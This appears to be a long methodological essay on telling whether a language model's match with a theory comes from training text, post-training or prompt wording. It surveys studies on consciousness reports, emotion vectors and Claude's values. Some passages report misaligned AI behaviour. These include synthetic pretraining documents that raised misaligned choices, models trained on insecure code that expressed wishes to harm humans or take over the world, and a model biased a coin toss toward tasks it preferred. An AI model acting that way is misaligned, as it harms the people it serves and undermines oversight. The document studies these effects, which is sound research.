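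The added documents about misaligned AI raised misaligned choices by six points in the situations they described, but had no effect in the others. This looks more like learning what happens in particular stories than acquiring a general disposition. The added documents about aligned AI worked in both sets of situations.

We should be careful with the figures near 50%, because a model choosing by coin toss would make misaligned choices half the time. The unfiltered model's 45% is therefore poor evidence that it tended towards misalignment. The differences between the models are more informative than any single score.

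Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse replies. The effect of the aligned documents lasted. When the researchers used a system prompt to instruct the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on those documents made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

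But the model with extra documents about misaligned AI now made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered model, with or without that system prompt. If stories about bad AI simply produced bad AI, this model should have remained the worst of the four. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target, but they have not shown this. When they added the misaligned documents only near the end of pretraining, some of the increase in misaligned choices persisted.

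Someone who can examine only finished models might compare the unfiltered model with the one that got the extra stories and conclude that the stories were harmless or even beneficial, although they had made the model worse before post-training.

The experiment is also limited because the models are small, the team trained each version only once, and choosing between two written options is very different from taking over a computer system. But there is some evidence from another subject. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a model on a small number of synthetic documents, written like pretraining text, to improve its reasoning about animal welfare. It scored 77% on their benchmark, while a model given comparable instruction training scored 40%.

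For the researcher with six categories, the risk of contamination depends on how public her theory is. If she thought of it last month and told nobody, we can rule out contamination, but common origin could still explain the match.

### When the theory is already in the language

Psychologists often describe emotions by their valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and their arousal, from calm to intense. Plotted on these two dimensions, emotions form a rough circle called the affective circumplex, where "excited" and "serene" are both pleasant but far apart in arousal.

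In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found something close to this map inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, averaged it for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions. This gave each emotion a vector, a list of numbers that represents a direction in the model's internal activity.

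They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The first direction accounted for 26% of the variation and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounted for 15% and separated serene, reflective states from angry or playful ones. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, positions along the first direction correlated 0.81 with the ratings of pleasantness, and positions along the second correlated 0.66 with the ratings of arousal.

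Sofroniew and colleagues write that the result is not particularly surprising, and they don't claim that it confirms a theory of human emotion. They expect that a simple embedding model would produce a similar structure from the stories, or even from the emotion words alone. An embedding model turns text into vectors according to how people use words. It puts "joyful" near "elated" because the two appear in similar sentences, and nobody supposes that it has felt either emotion.

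If shared training data explains the match, the circumplex was already in the text. People write differently about pleasant and unpleasant feelings, and about mild and strong ones, so a system that learns to predict their writing will pick up both dimensions. The match is good evidence that the model organises emotion concepts roughly as people do, but it adds little to the evidence that emotions in general have this structure, because that evidence also came from people.

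Even if a common origin explains the match, the vectors still affect what the model does. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of activities and gave each activity an Elo score, a rating like those of chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector to the model's activations while it processed an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that the mechanisms may be quite unlike those of human emotion and do not imply that the model feels anything.

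Their remark about embeddings suggests an easy check for anyone who finds a theory in a model: looking for it in something much simpler that learned from the same kind of text. The six-category researcher could apply her definitions to 500 answers that people wrote on an advice forum. If she found the six categories there in about the same proportions, she would have learned from her transcripts that the model writes like people on forums.

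### Agreement between model families

A researcher who suspects that a pattern comes from one model's training data may be reassured when models from several companies show it too. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt, 2025) makes this kind of argument about models' descriptions of their own experience. Several theories of consciousness give self-referential processes an important role. Berg and colleagues tried to induce something like this by telling models to "focus on any focus itself" and keep feeding their output back into their input. They then asked what, if anything, the direct subjective experience was.

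Seven models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families each answered 50 times. Six reported an experience in 96 to 100% of trials, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 66%. In a further experiment, the models described their current state in five adjectives. Berg and colleagues converted each set of adjectives into a vector and measured how similar the sets were. The average similarity was 0.657 after the self-referential instruction, higher than in any control condition. They argue that this convergence is surprising because the families' different training texts, designs and post-training should by default produce different answers.

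Berg and colleagues did more than most to rule out simpler explanations. They had one control group of conversations in which the model wrote a history of the Roman empire, another in which it generated ideas about consciousness, and a third in which it got only the final question. Except in Claude 4 Opus, reports of experience were almost absent from all three, so merely raising the topic of consciousness was not enough. (Claude 4 Opus reported experience in every trial with the question alone.)

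They also tested whether the claims of consciousness were role-play. In Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, they adjusted internal features associated with deception and role-play. If the claims were role-play, strengthening these features should have made the claims more frequent. Instead, the model affirmed that it was conscious in 16% of trials when they strengthened the features and in 96% when they suppressed them.

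The controls make several simple explanations less likely, but they don't rule out a common origin in the training data. An instruction to keep one's attention on the present resembles meditation guidance, and people have written at length about what they notice when they meditate. Asking for ideas about consciousness draws on a different kind of writing, so a closer control would tell the model to keep its attention on a candle flame and then ask the same question. If the answers were just as rich, self-reference would not be what makes them rich.

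Berg and colleagues acknowledge that models might draw on human self-description in their pretraining text without representing this internally as role-play. In that case, adjusting the role-play features would not reveal the imitation.

The adjectives are weaker evidence than they first appear. The average similarity was 0.628 after the Roman history and only 0.029 higher after the self-referential instruction. The reported p-value, a measure of how surprising a difference would be if only chance were at work, is extremely small, but it is based on 9,591 pairs that are far from independent. These are all the possible pairs of 139 sets of adjectives, so each set appears in 138 of them, and some pairs join two answers from the same model.

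The families are also less separate than their names suggest. Like the twelve models in the earlier example, they learned from much the same text. Developers also often train a new model on an older one's outputs, a practice called distillation. EleutherAI's *Research Notes* report that distillation can pass a preference from one model to another even when the two differ in training corpus, size and architecture. Post-training is another source of agreement. DeTure measured denials of consciousness in 115 models from more than 25 providers, and *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) attributes these widespread denials to developers training models to deny that they are conscious.

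Other model families agree on the opposite answer when asked without the self-referential instruction. In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) put about 50 questions on consciousness to Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The models said that humans are conscious but denied being conscious themselves. Kaiser and Enderby also trained classifiers to detect from a model's internal activity whether it treats "yes" as the true answer, regardless of what it has been told to say. They found no clear sign that the denials were untruthful.

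This is hard to reconcile with Berg and colleagues' suggestion that the denials may be the performance, though the two teams used different prompts and methods. In both studies, answers from different model families readily agreed, so we can't use that agreement to decide which answer to believe.

### Finding out what the model learned from

The first step is to check whether the theory appears in the training text, and how often, which is possible when the developer publishes that text. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced statements such as denials of consciousness through two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo 2, whose developers released their data and intermediate versions. The standard denial was almost absent from the large pretraining corpora but common in the small collections of example conversations used in post-training. Someone who filtered only the pretraining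 text would therefore have missed the source.

Most developers don't publish their training text, so researchers try to infer what is in it. A popular method is to give the model the beginning of a document and see whether it produces the rest. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, tried this on seven models with problems from a mathematics competition held after all of them had finished training. Given the first 80% of a problem, the models reproduced the rest exactly in 6.2% of cases, although it could not have been in their training data. The rest was often just a short request such as "Find m+n". Given 60% or less of the problem, they produced no such false alarms.

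The method can also miss contamination. Earlier work found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems in a well-known benchmark word for word. Anand tested a model that another developer had built from it and found hardly any such recall. Further training may remove the ability to recite a text while leaving some of what the model learned from it. He therefore advises treating a clean result as only weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated. This caution applies even more to a theory, since a model could learn the six categories from a paraphrase and never be able to recite the paper.

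### Taking the theory out, or adding more of it

A filtering experiment gets around the problem of detection by making sure that the model never learns from the theory. It has four steps.

1. List the theory's names, terms and close paraphrases, and remove the documents that contain them. A word list alone will remove too much, so EleutherAI's filter in *Deep Ignorance* passes documents with two or more blocked terms to a small classifier, which makes a second judgement.
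2. Replace the lost text with the same amount of other text. Apply the same filter to the conversations used in post-training.
3. Train one model on the filtered text and another on the full text, with everything else the same.
4. Collect ordinary conversations from both, and have people who don't know which model wrote which look for the categories.

If the filtered model no longer shows the match, contamination probably caused it. The experimenters should also train a third model on data with an equal amount of unrelated text removed, in case any large cut would have had the same effect.

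If the match survives, contamination is a poor explanation, but common origin is just as likely as before. To test common origin, the experimenters would have to remove examples of the behaviour as well as discussion of the theory. For the category of analogy, this would mean deleting every document that compares one thing to another, which would remove much of the training data.

Varying the amount of relevant text in the training data is more informative than removing it once. If the text causes the match, more of it should usually produce more of the behaviour. The results of Tice and colleagues can be read as a rough test of this. On the article questions, their models made misaligned choices 31% of the time when trained with little text about AI, 45% with the usual amount, and 51% with extra stories about misaligned AI. On the withheld questions, the rates were 22%, 40% and 40%, which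 suggests that the extra stories had no further effect beyond the situations they described. The comparison is imperfect because the extra stories were synthetic and not simply more of the text that the filter removed. Post-training also reversed part of the pattern, so an experimenter should measure the effect of each amount both before and after post-training.

### Models from before the theory

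Filtering is never perfect, so it would be better to use a model trained only on text that predates the theory. Several groups have built such models from old books. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 7.24 billion parameters, trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913.

Scanned copies of old books contain modern text, such as library stamps and notes added by scanning software. According to Luo and colleagues, an earlier model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 writes "Digitized by Google". Another, with a supposed cutoff of 1930, can name the American president of 1936.

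Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, catalogue numbers, web addresses and publishers' details. Example conversations written by a modern model would bring modern ideas into post-training, so the researchers built every reply from the words of a passage published before 1913, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". However, a modern model, Claude Opus, wrote the questions for one set of 1,000 examples, which people then checked for modern knowledge.

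Luo and colleagues tested the result on 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. They measured the probability each model assigned to a sentence describing the event and its date. Models trained on historical text assigned lower probabilities to events after their cutoffs than to earlier ones, while a modern Llama model assigned about the same probability throughout. They also asked the models for the dates of events, since a correct answer about a later event would reveal a leak.

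Such a model would be very useful for testing some theories. The Big Five Inventory dates from 1991, so if the 1913 model answered its questions on extraversion consistently, it could not have learned to do so from the questionnaire. But people were already describing their neighbours as talkative and sociable in 1900, so the questionnaire and the model's answers could still have a common origin.

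For the six categories of reasoning, 1913 is far too late.

Models trained on old text are also weaker. On a test of easy school science questions, the 1913 model scored 43.3%, while a smaller modern model, Qwen3-4B, scored 77.4%. If the 1913 model never corrected itself, we might not know whether it lacked the right training texts or the ability to notice a mistake.

### Theories that came after the model

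It is much easier to keep the model and choose a newer theory. If a model finished training in January and a theorist first published her categories that June, the model cannot have learned them from her paper. The researcher should save the exact version of the model, turn off web search and apply the categories without changing them.

A theorist checking whether her theory was published after a model's training cutoff would have to be careful about both dates. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, searched the training text of OLMo 2 for documents from the US central bank. The latest were from November 2022, about a year before the model's stated cutoff, so a stated cutoff can be wrong for a particular subject. A theory's ideas may also be online before the theory is published. The theorist may have spent years trying them out on a blog, and Anand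 notes that versions of some problems from a 2025 mathematics competition were online before the competition.

Arunkumar and colleagues also show that a model can score above chance on questions whose answers were not in its training data. They gave models a date and asked whether the American economy had grown by more than 2% in that quarter. They scored the answers on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model trained only on text up to 2011 scored 0.60 on quarters from 2012 to 2024, because it had learned expectations about dates and periods that happened to help. The researchers therefore compared modern models with models whose training data could not have contained the outcomes, rather than with chance, on the same questions.

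A test of a taxonomy needs the same kind of comparison. Suppose we find the six categories in 70% of transcripts from a model that could have learned from the theory, and in 65% of transcripts from an otherwise similar model that could not. Contamination would then explain at most a small part of the match, and we would still not know whether the rest came from common origin or from the theory being true.

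New theories are often made from old ideas, as the six categories are. So a theory published after the model's training cutoff is a good test of common origin only if it predicts something that people have rarely described or done in writing.

### Theories that nobody believes

A researcher can learn how easily training text produces a match by inventing a theory that she knows to be false. Suppose she makes up a habit called "mirroring", in which an AI always works out the answer to the opposite question before answering the one it was asked. She first checks that models hardly ever do this. Then she writes several thousand articles, stories and reviews that describe mirroring as a well-known feature of AI systems, and adds them to the pretraining text of one model. A second model gets the same number of documents about something else.

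If the first model starts mirroring in ordinary conversations, her documents have created a match with a theory that was false when she wrote it. She could also use the proportion of conversations that show mirroring to better estimate how strongly contamination predicts a match, which she would otherwise have to guess. If the model doesn't start mirroring, contamination becomes a less plausible explanation for matches with theories that have had a similar amount of publicity.

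Tice and colleagues came closest to this experiment, but their ordinary web text already contained the idea of a misaligned AI. Nobody seems to have published a version with a wholly invented taxonomy of reasoning.

An easier version of the test doesn't require changing the model. The researcher invents a plausible set of categories and looks for it in her existing transcripts. If it fits as well as her real taxonomy, she should doubt that the original match supports her theory. But she won't know whether the training text is the cause, because a reader inclined to see the categories could produce the same result.

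### A model that has never heard of consciousness

Consciousness is probably the hardest case for filtering. Models that talk about inner experience have learned from people who do the same, so one proposed test is to train a model on text that never mentions such experience. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) traces the idea to a 2023 interview with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who credited it to his colleague Ilya Sutskever. If such a model began to describe something like experience on its own, imitation would be a much less convincing explanation.

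The experimenters would first have to decide what to remove. They could easily delete the words "consciousness" and "qualia", but the model could still learn how a being with experiences talks from first-person stories, and learn about wondering, remembering, pretending and suffering in silence from characters in novels. If the filter also removed novels and most letters, diaries and conversations, the model might not understand people well enough for its answers to be useful.

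Even a thorough filter would leave clues. A model could learn from medical texts that patients under anaesthetic do not respond and later say they remember nothing, and work out much of the idea of experience from there. Similarly, small language models can often handle a grammatical construction that researchers have removed from their training text, because related constructions give enough evidence. A model that came up with the idea of experience might therefore have reconstructed it from writing about related subjects.

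One remedy is to train another model on text with a different concept, such as love, filtered out. If this model talks about love as readily as the first model talks about experience, both are probably reconstructing missing concepts, and consciousness is not a special case. If the concepts return at very different rates, the difference needs explaining, although one concept may just leave more clues in the remaining text than the other.

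Experimenters can't usefully ask a model whether it is conscious if it has never seen the word, and explaining the word would reintroduce the ideas that the filter removed. They could instead look for the odd intuitions that people have about experience, for example by asking whether two people could agree on the names of all the colours while the colours looked different to each of them. This question avoids the filtered vocabulary, but the word "looked" already conveys much of the idea of subjective experience.

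The test could also be expensive. People considering it estimate that the computing for a sufficiently large model would cost between $3 million and $30 million, because they think small models aren't capable of the relevant kind of introspection. Others think much smaller models might already be informative. People have started working with models of a few billion parameters and have found it difficult to filter the training data reliably, but no results seem to have come out yet.

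A more radical approach uses no human text. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) proposes studying artificial agents that start with almost no language and develop their own signals to carry out tasks together. Structure in those signals cannot come from human writing about experience. But the agents can't tell us about themselves in English, so researchers have to interpret the signals with their own theories in mind.

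### If the match survives, and if it disappears

Suppose the six-category researcher trains a filtered model. She now claims, more generally, that any capable reasoner would develop these six processes, and again gives this a starting probability of 20%. In her earlier calculation, filtering cut the probability of a match under the shared-data explanation to 0.1, and her estimate rose to 42% if the match survived. With the same invented figures, her estimate would fall to about 3.5% if the match disappeared.

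Real filters miss some of the text they should remove, and they also harm the model. If enough relevant text gets through that shared data would still produce a match with a probability of 0.6, finding a match after filtering raises her estimate only to 29%. If filtering harms the model so much that even a true theory would predict a match only half the time, finding no match lowers her estimate only to 15%. She needs to measure the two problems separately. She could have someone hide forbidden passages in the text to see how many the filter catches, and check for harm by testing the model on problems unrelated to her categories.

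A theory about AI systems in particular might predict that they seek power. If models stop seeking power when we remove stories about power-seeking machines from their training data, the theory may still correctly predict what current models will do, because they learn from those stories. But we could no longer claim that models would seek power whatever they learned from.

The causal claim about the original model is harder to refute by filtering the training data. A child who learns long division from a textbook does long division, even though she would never have done it without the book. Similarly, a model could learn six processes from human writing and then actually use them. If the behaviour disappears in a model trained on filtered data, we know that the original model needed the text, but not what it does with what it learned. To find that out, a researcher would have to change the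 original model's internal activity, as Sofroniew and colleagues did with the emotion vectors.

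## Categories the designer trained or prompted into the model

Filtering the pretraining text can't remove categories that someone puts into the model later. Suppose the six-category researcher takes a post-training job at an AI company. She writes example replies that use deduction, analogy and her other kinds of reasoning, and sets up rewards for replies like them. She later reads 500 ordinary conversations with the finished model and finds all six kinds. She didn't prompt for them, but she had trained the model to produce them.

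Her finding is a manipulation check, a test of whether an experimental treatment took effect. To study how sadness affects memory, a psychologist might show people a sad film and then ask whether they feel sad. If they do, the film worked, but their answers don't show that sadness is a basic emotion or that the psychologist has the right list of emotions. To validate the list, he would need evidence that his film didn't create.

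AI companies often design models around a list of values, such as the well-known "helpful, honest and harmless", which Askell and colleagues at Anthropic set out in 2021. If a company rewards these three in post-training and then finds them in conversations, it has learned that the training worked, but not that these three are the right way to divide up a model's values.

The same observation can have different likelihood ratios for different claims. Suppose the company would find the three values with probability 0.95 if the training had worked and 0.3 if it had failed. The ratio for "the training worked" is about 3.2, so finding the values is useful evidence for that claim. But successful training would produce the three values whether or not they were a good division, so the ratio for "the division is good" is close to 1.

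### Values in conversations with Claude

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) looked for values in real conversations with Anthropic's Claude models. They began with a random sample of 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, 91% of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A smaller Claude model discarded those that called for little subjective judgement, which left 308,210. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each remaining conversation and named the values the assistant had expressed, using one to four words for each.

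This produced 3,307 different values, with an average of four mentions per conversation. The most common were helpfulness, in 23.4% of conversations, and professionalism, in 22.9%. The team used software to sort the values into a hierarchy and edited the names by hand. The top-level groups were practical values (31.4% of all mentions), epistemic values, which concern knowledge (22.2%), social values (21.4%), protective values (13.9%) and personal values (11.1%). There were five groups because the team had asked the software for five.

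Huang and colleagues then related the values to the three that had guided Claude's training. "Accessibility" fitted helpfulness, "historical accuracy" fitted honesty and "child safety" fitted harmlessness. They conclude that this helps establish that the system is "generally behaving as intended". In *Values in the wild*, a summary for general readers, Anthropic concludes that its training broadly worked. Both conclusions are about whether the training worked, and the study gives them reasonable support.

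The fit does not support the three-way division itself, because other divisions fit the same data. Huang and colleagues report that every value in two well-known theories of human values, Shalom Schwartz's and Milton Rokeach's, seems to have an equivalent among the 3,307 labels. Rokeach's theory has 36 values, and versions of Schwartz's have between 10 and 19. *ABench* (2026) groups 16 core values under social order, survival guarantee and civilization progress. We could file "child safety" under its core value of security and "historical accuracy" under integrity. With more than 3,000 labels, it would be hard to invent a sensible division with no examples.

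Claude's post-training could also have influenced both its behaviour and the labels it gave that behaviour. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may be predisposed to find helpful behaviour because its training emphasised helpfulness. They add that Claude might also label its own replies more accurately, since it may understand the principles behind them. Six reviewers checked the labels on 80 conversations and accepted 98.8% of them, but the team did not test whether the reviewers agreed with one another.

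The instructions to the labelling model made helpfulness easy to find, because they began by telling it to look for places where the AI endorses the user's values and "helps the user achieve them". Huang and colleagues give an example from a public log of a ChatGPT conversation, in which a user wanted shorter product titles. The assistant shortened them, and the labelling model recorded helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence. Under a stricter prompt that counted only values the assistant had stated, the answer was "none". Some of the 23.4% may therefore mean only that the model did what someone asked. The team considered leaving out this baseline helpfulness but kept it because it makes up so much of what Claude expresses.

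### Later studies of the same kind

*How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) uses the same extraction method and defines AI values as behavioural traits that a model can express in text. This definition avoids any claim about what is inside the model.

Anthropic's July 2026 follow-up, *Claude's values across models and languages*, comes closer to testing a division. Researchers merged the 3,307 values into 339 by hand. Claude then marked each one as present or absent in 309,815 conversations, drawn equally from three models and 20 languages. The researchers used a statistical technique to find which values tended to occur together, after controlling for the task, the topic and the user's own values. They found four main axes: deference versus caution, warmth versus rigor, depth versus brevity, and candor versus execution.

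These axes don't look much like helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Accommodating the user and reducing harm are at opposite ends of one axis, while transparency contributes to two others. But I don't think this counts heavily against the three-way division, since the four axes together capture only 15% of the variation. The technique also depends on differences between conversations, so if training had made Claude equally honest in every conversation, honesty could not have formed an axis.

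The researchers observe that their results agree with people's impressions. Users had noticed that Claude Opus 4.7 hedges a lot, and Anthropic had described Claude Sonnet 4.6 as warm at launch. They take this as a sign that the method is "tracking something real". The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* objects that Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels and that a match with Anthropic's own descriptions is not an independent check. The users' comments are better evidence than Anthropic's description, though some of those users had probably read it.

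Claude expressed more warmth in Hindi and Arabic and more rigor in English and Russian. Nobody seems to have intended these differences, so finding them isn't a simple manipulation check. Anthropic's published principles for Claude don't specify how its values should vary by language, and the researchers don't yet know what causes the variation.

Designers also change their minds about which values they want. Anthropic writes in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that it wants Claude to be "exceptionally helpful while also being honest, thoughtful, and caring about the world". If training on this document works, a theory of four values will match the model's behaviour as well as the earlier theory of three did.

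Some researchers take their test categories from the principles that developers publish for their models. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a list of 16 "Shared AI Values" that Chiu and colleagues drew from Anthropic's and OpenAI's principles. To test for these values, Chiu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet turn each of 1,040 questions into ten dilemmas. The test may be a good way to learn which of its intended values a Claude model puts first. But if Claude's choices fit the 16 categories, that is poor evidence for the categories, because they come partly from Anthropic's own principles.

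### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues also work for the company whose models they describe. According to their persona selection model, a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. A polite and helpful assistant fits this theory, but it also fits any other theory on which post-training works. The theory gets more support when it explains behaviour that post-training did not aim to produce.

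Emergent misalignment is the best example. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, and it began to express desires to harm humans or take over the world. Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of person would give such an answer. Someone who slips security flaws into another person's code is more likely to be malicious, so the training makes the Assistant more like a malicious person.

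The explanation also implies that the wider misalignment should disappear if the user's request had openly asked for insecure code, because writing it would then show only that the Assistant follows instructions. Marks and colleagues report that this happens. The code is essentially the same in both cases, so it is hard to explain the difference by saying that models repeat whatever they are trained on.

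Other examples are weaker evidence. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Presumably no developer wanted these responses. They fit the persona selection model, but we would also expect some of this behaviour from any system that learned to write from humans.

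Marks and colleagues were mostly explaining results that others had already published, so by Worrall's standard it matters how far those results shaped the theory. They trace its main ideas to writers from 2022 onwards, before the work on insecure code. The theory is also easy to fit to awkward results. When Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that 3 + 5 = 8 was incorrect and then that it was correct, they attributed this to a model trying and failing to portray a consistent character. That may be true, but if every strange reply can be explained as a failed portrayal, such replies will rarely count against the theory.

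A riskier prediction concerns future models. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a shorter version of the article, raises the possibility that longer and more intensive post-training will make models less persona-like. Marks and colleagues didn't have the impression that this happened in 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they didn't measure it.

### Words that the prompt supplies

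A designer can also put categories into a model without training it, because a word in the prompt usually makes that word and related ones more probable in the reply. The word might come from a system prompt, an earlier turn or a memory file (notes that software saves from past conversations and adds to new ones).

Suppose the researcher has spent a month discussing her theory with a chatbot, and its memory file now includes the note "interested in six kinds of reasoning". She opens a new conversation and asks for help with a tax form. The model explains a rule and remarks that it is relying on an appeal to authority. Her category was already in the prompt before she typed anything, but she may be delighted because she thinks the model used it unprompted. Nim's trainers made a similar mistake when they unknowingly cued his signs.

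Huang and colleagues found that Claude often repeated users' values in ordinary use. When users expressed professionalism, Claude expressed it too in 69.1% of conversations, compared with 22.9% across the whole sample. The topic probably explains part of the difference, since a user who wants a professional letter needs a professional reply. The researchers also describe a harder case, in which a model writes a prayer at a user's request. The labelling model might record "religious devotion" as the AI's value, although the user requested the religious content.

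Experiments can measure the effect of wording more directly. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), the experimenters injected a concept, such as bread, into a model's internal activity and tested whether the model could detect the injection and name the concept. They then repeated the test with the concept's name in an earlier turn, so that the model appeared to have acknowledged its instructions with "Bread." instead of "Ok." In a Qwen model, this raised correct naming from 2.2–12.0% to 10.9–26.7% at most of the layers where they injected the concept. Naming improved by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by at most 11.4. Anyone who saw only the final answers would have overestimated how well the model could identify its own internal states.

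A hint about the expected result can have an even larger effect. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), researchers asked models that answer questions using both pictures and text what they would answer if one of the two were missing. They told the models in the prompt that repeating the current answer was expected if the missing input would have added nothing. When they removed this remark for two of the models, the median predicted rate of changed answers on a set of film data rose from 10.3% to 32.0%.

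The researchers in that experiment also tried four alternative prompts, which gave them 64 comparisons between the models' predictions and their behaviour when the input was actually missing. In 52 of them, the answers changed more than the models had predicted. The tendency to underestimate the change mostly held across wordings, although the size of the models' self-reports depended heavily on the prompt.

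The wording of a question, even the word "you", can change a model's answer. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares questions about the model itself with the same questions about a generic AI agent. On six tests where a high rate of some behaviour would be harmful, asking about the model itself lowered the predicted rate by 0.15 without making the prediction more accurate. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the results, so it should be treated as descriptive, not as a confirmed hypothesis. *Don't Ask* (2026) cites earlier work in which models' answers shifted with the order of the options and with harmless rephrasing.

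### Taking the words out again

The obvious test is to remove the vocabulary. The researcher should start new conversations with memory turned off, and read the system prompt if she can, or use a version of the model without one. She should also avoid naming or paraphrasing her categories. If the model then stops calling its reasoning an appeal to authority, the label came from the prompt. The model could still be appealing to authority, so she has to check the reasoning separately from the label.

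*When Models Examine Themselves* (2026) uses a version of this test. The researchers asked models to examine themselves and invent words for what they found, "if anything". The prompts contained none of the words the researchers were interested in. Llama 70B produced "shimmer", "pulse" and "void", among others, while Qwen 2.5-32B produced "mirror" and "resonance". Under a second prompt, which discouraged talk of inner experience, several runs ended with words such as "nothing" and "absence".

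The design rules out simple copying from the prompt, but the words could still come from fiction about machines or from pretraining text about meditation, which is also a possible source in Berg and colleagues' experiment.

Even a neutral prompt can influence the answers. Šekrst found that a formatting instruction, which gave no hint about consciousness, reversed a third of a model's verdicts on the subject. Researchers should therefore use several prompts that omit the category names, and trust only the patterns that most of them produce.

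### Comparing models with different training

A researcher who suspects that post-training produced the match can compare the finished model with its base model, which has only been pretrained. Marks and colleagues did this with a coin toss. They wrote a message in which a user offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 a problem about dice if the coin lands heads and a request to help poison a city's water if it lands tails. The message ended just before the result, and the model had to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. They built 50 versions from five tasks that the model likes and five that it dislikes, swapping which side of the coin led to which task. The finished model systematically favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while the base model gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

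Post-training therefore produced the bias. But developers train models to write the assistant's replies, and here the model was finishing the user's message. Its preferences had spread to a situation unlike those it was trained on. Marks and colleagues note that several theories are consistent with this, including some in which the model itself, not just the Assistant character, has acquired preferences.

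To collect ordinary conversations from a base model, researchers have to prompt it to write a dialogue. Askell and colleagues did this with 14 sample conversations in which the assistant behaves helpfully. Someone looking for helpfulness in the model's behaviour could not use those samples, because they prompt the model to be helpful. The samples would have to include unhelpful assistants too.

If the base model shows the categories as often as the post-trained model, post-training did not create them, and shared training data is again the main rival explanation. For example, Lu and colleagues found that a direction in models' internal activity that marks the Assistant character already exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional humans.

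Comparing models from different developers can show how much a match depends on one company's aims. Šekrst points out that Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to remain uncertain about whether it is conscious, while OLMo's developer gave it no such instruction. According to *Model Welfare Assessment*, an outside summary of part of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, the model expressed high uncertainty about its moral status in 100% of interviews. OLMo's standard answer is a flat denial that it is conscious. A theory that AI systems are naturally uncertain about their own minds would therefore match Claude's answers but not OLMo's.

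The same summary reports that Mythos Preview was the least susceptible of seven models to leading interviewers. A well-rehearsed answer would also be steady, so this steadiness does not by itself show that the answers reflect something real in the model. The commentary *Opus 4.7 Part 3* makes a related complaint that a different Claude model answers questions about its welfare as though it had been trained in how to answer them.

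Comparisons between models are unreliable if people use the models for different things. In Huang and colleagues' data, Claude 3 Opus strongly resisted users' values in 9.5% of conversations and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 3.0%, but Opus users more often wanted academic papers and fiction. In creative writing, Opus resisted slightly less often than the mostly-Sonnet sample (7.9% against 9.4%), and in software development it didn't strongly resist at all. Researchers should therefore give every model the same requests.

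Almost every developer has also tried to make a model helpful, honest and harmless, but different companies' models still rank values quite differently. In a later study, Anthropic had twelve models from several developers choose between pairs of the 3,307 values and found many cases where they behaved differently. A cleaner experiment would give copies of one base model different post-training. One copy would learn the three values, another would learn a rival list of five, and both would then answer the same requests. If each copy matched the list it had learned, we could not tell from either match which list was better.

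### When a trained-in match is still informative

A designer who has trained categories into a model can still learn about them from how the model behaves in situations the training did not cover. If she rewarded self-correction only in arithmetic and the model also starts to correct itself when it discusses history, she has found behaviour that she did not directly train. Similarly, training on Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI also improved choices in situations that the documents did not describe.

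How far a trained category spreads also bears on whether the theory divides reasoning well. She could reward self-correction in arithmetic and then measure all six kinds of reasoning in other subjects. If self-correction became more common in discussions of history, law and cookery while the other five kinds stayed about the same, she would have some evidence that the model treats self-correction as one thing, distinct from the rest. If all six became more common, she may have trained a general habit of looking careful. For a fair comparison with rival theories, she should repeat the experiment with categories that cut across her own, such as "reasoning that mentions other people", and see whether they spread as selectively.

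## How a taxonomy steers the people and models who read the outputs

Suppose the six-category researcher's model never learned about the theory, and nobody rewarded it for deduction or analogy. She could still find all six kinds of reasoning in transcripts that contain none of them, because she reads with the six definitions in mind.

Clinical psychologists have made this mistake with their own tests. In the 1960s, many asked patients to draw a person and looked in the drawing for signs of the patient's troubles. They believed, for example, that suspicious patients drew unusual eyes. Clinicians continued to see such connections even though studies repeatedly failed to find them.

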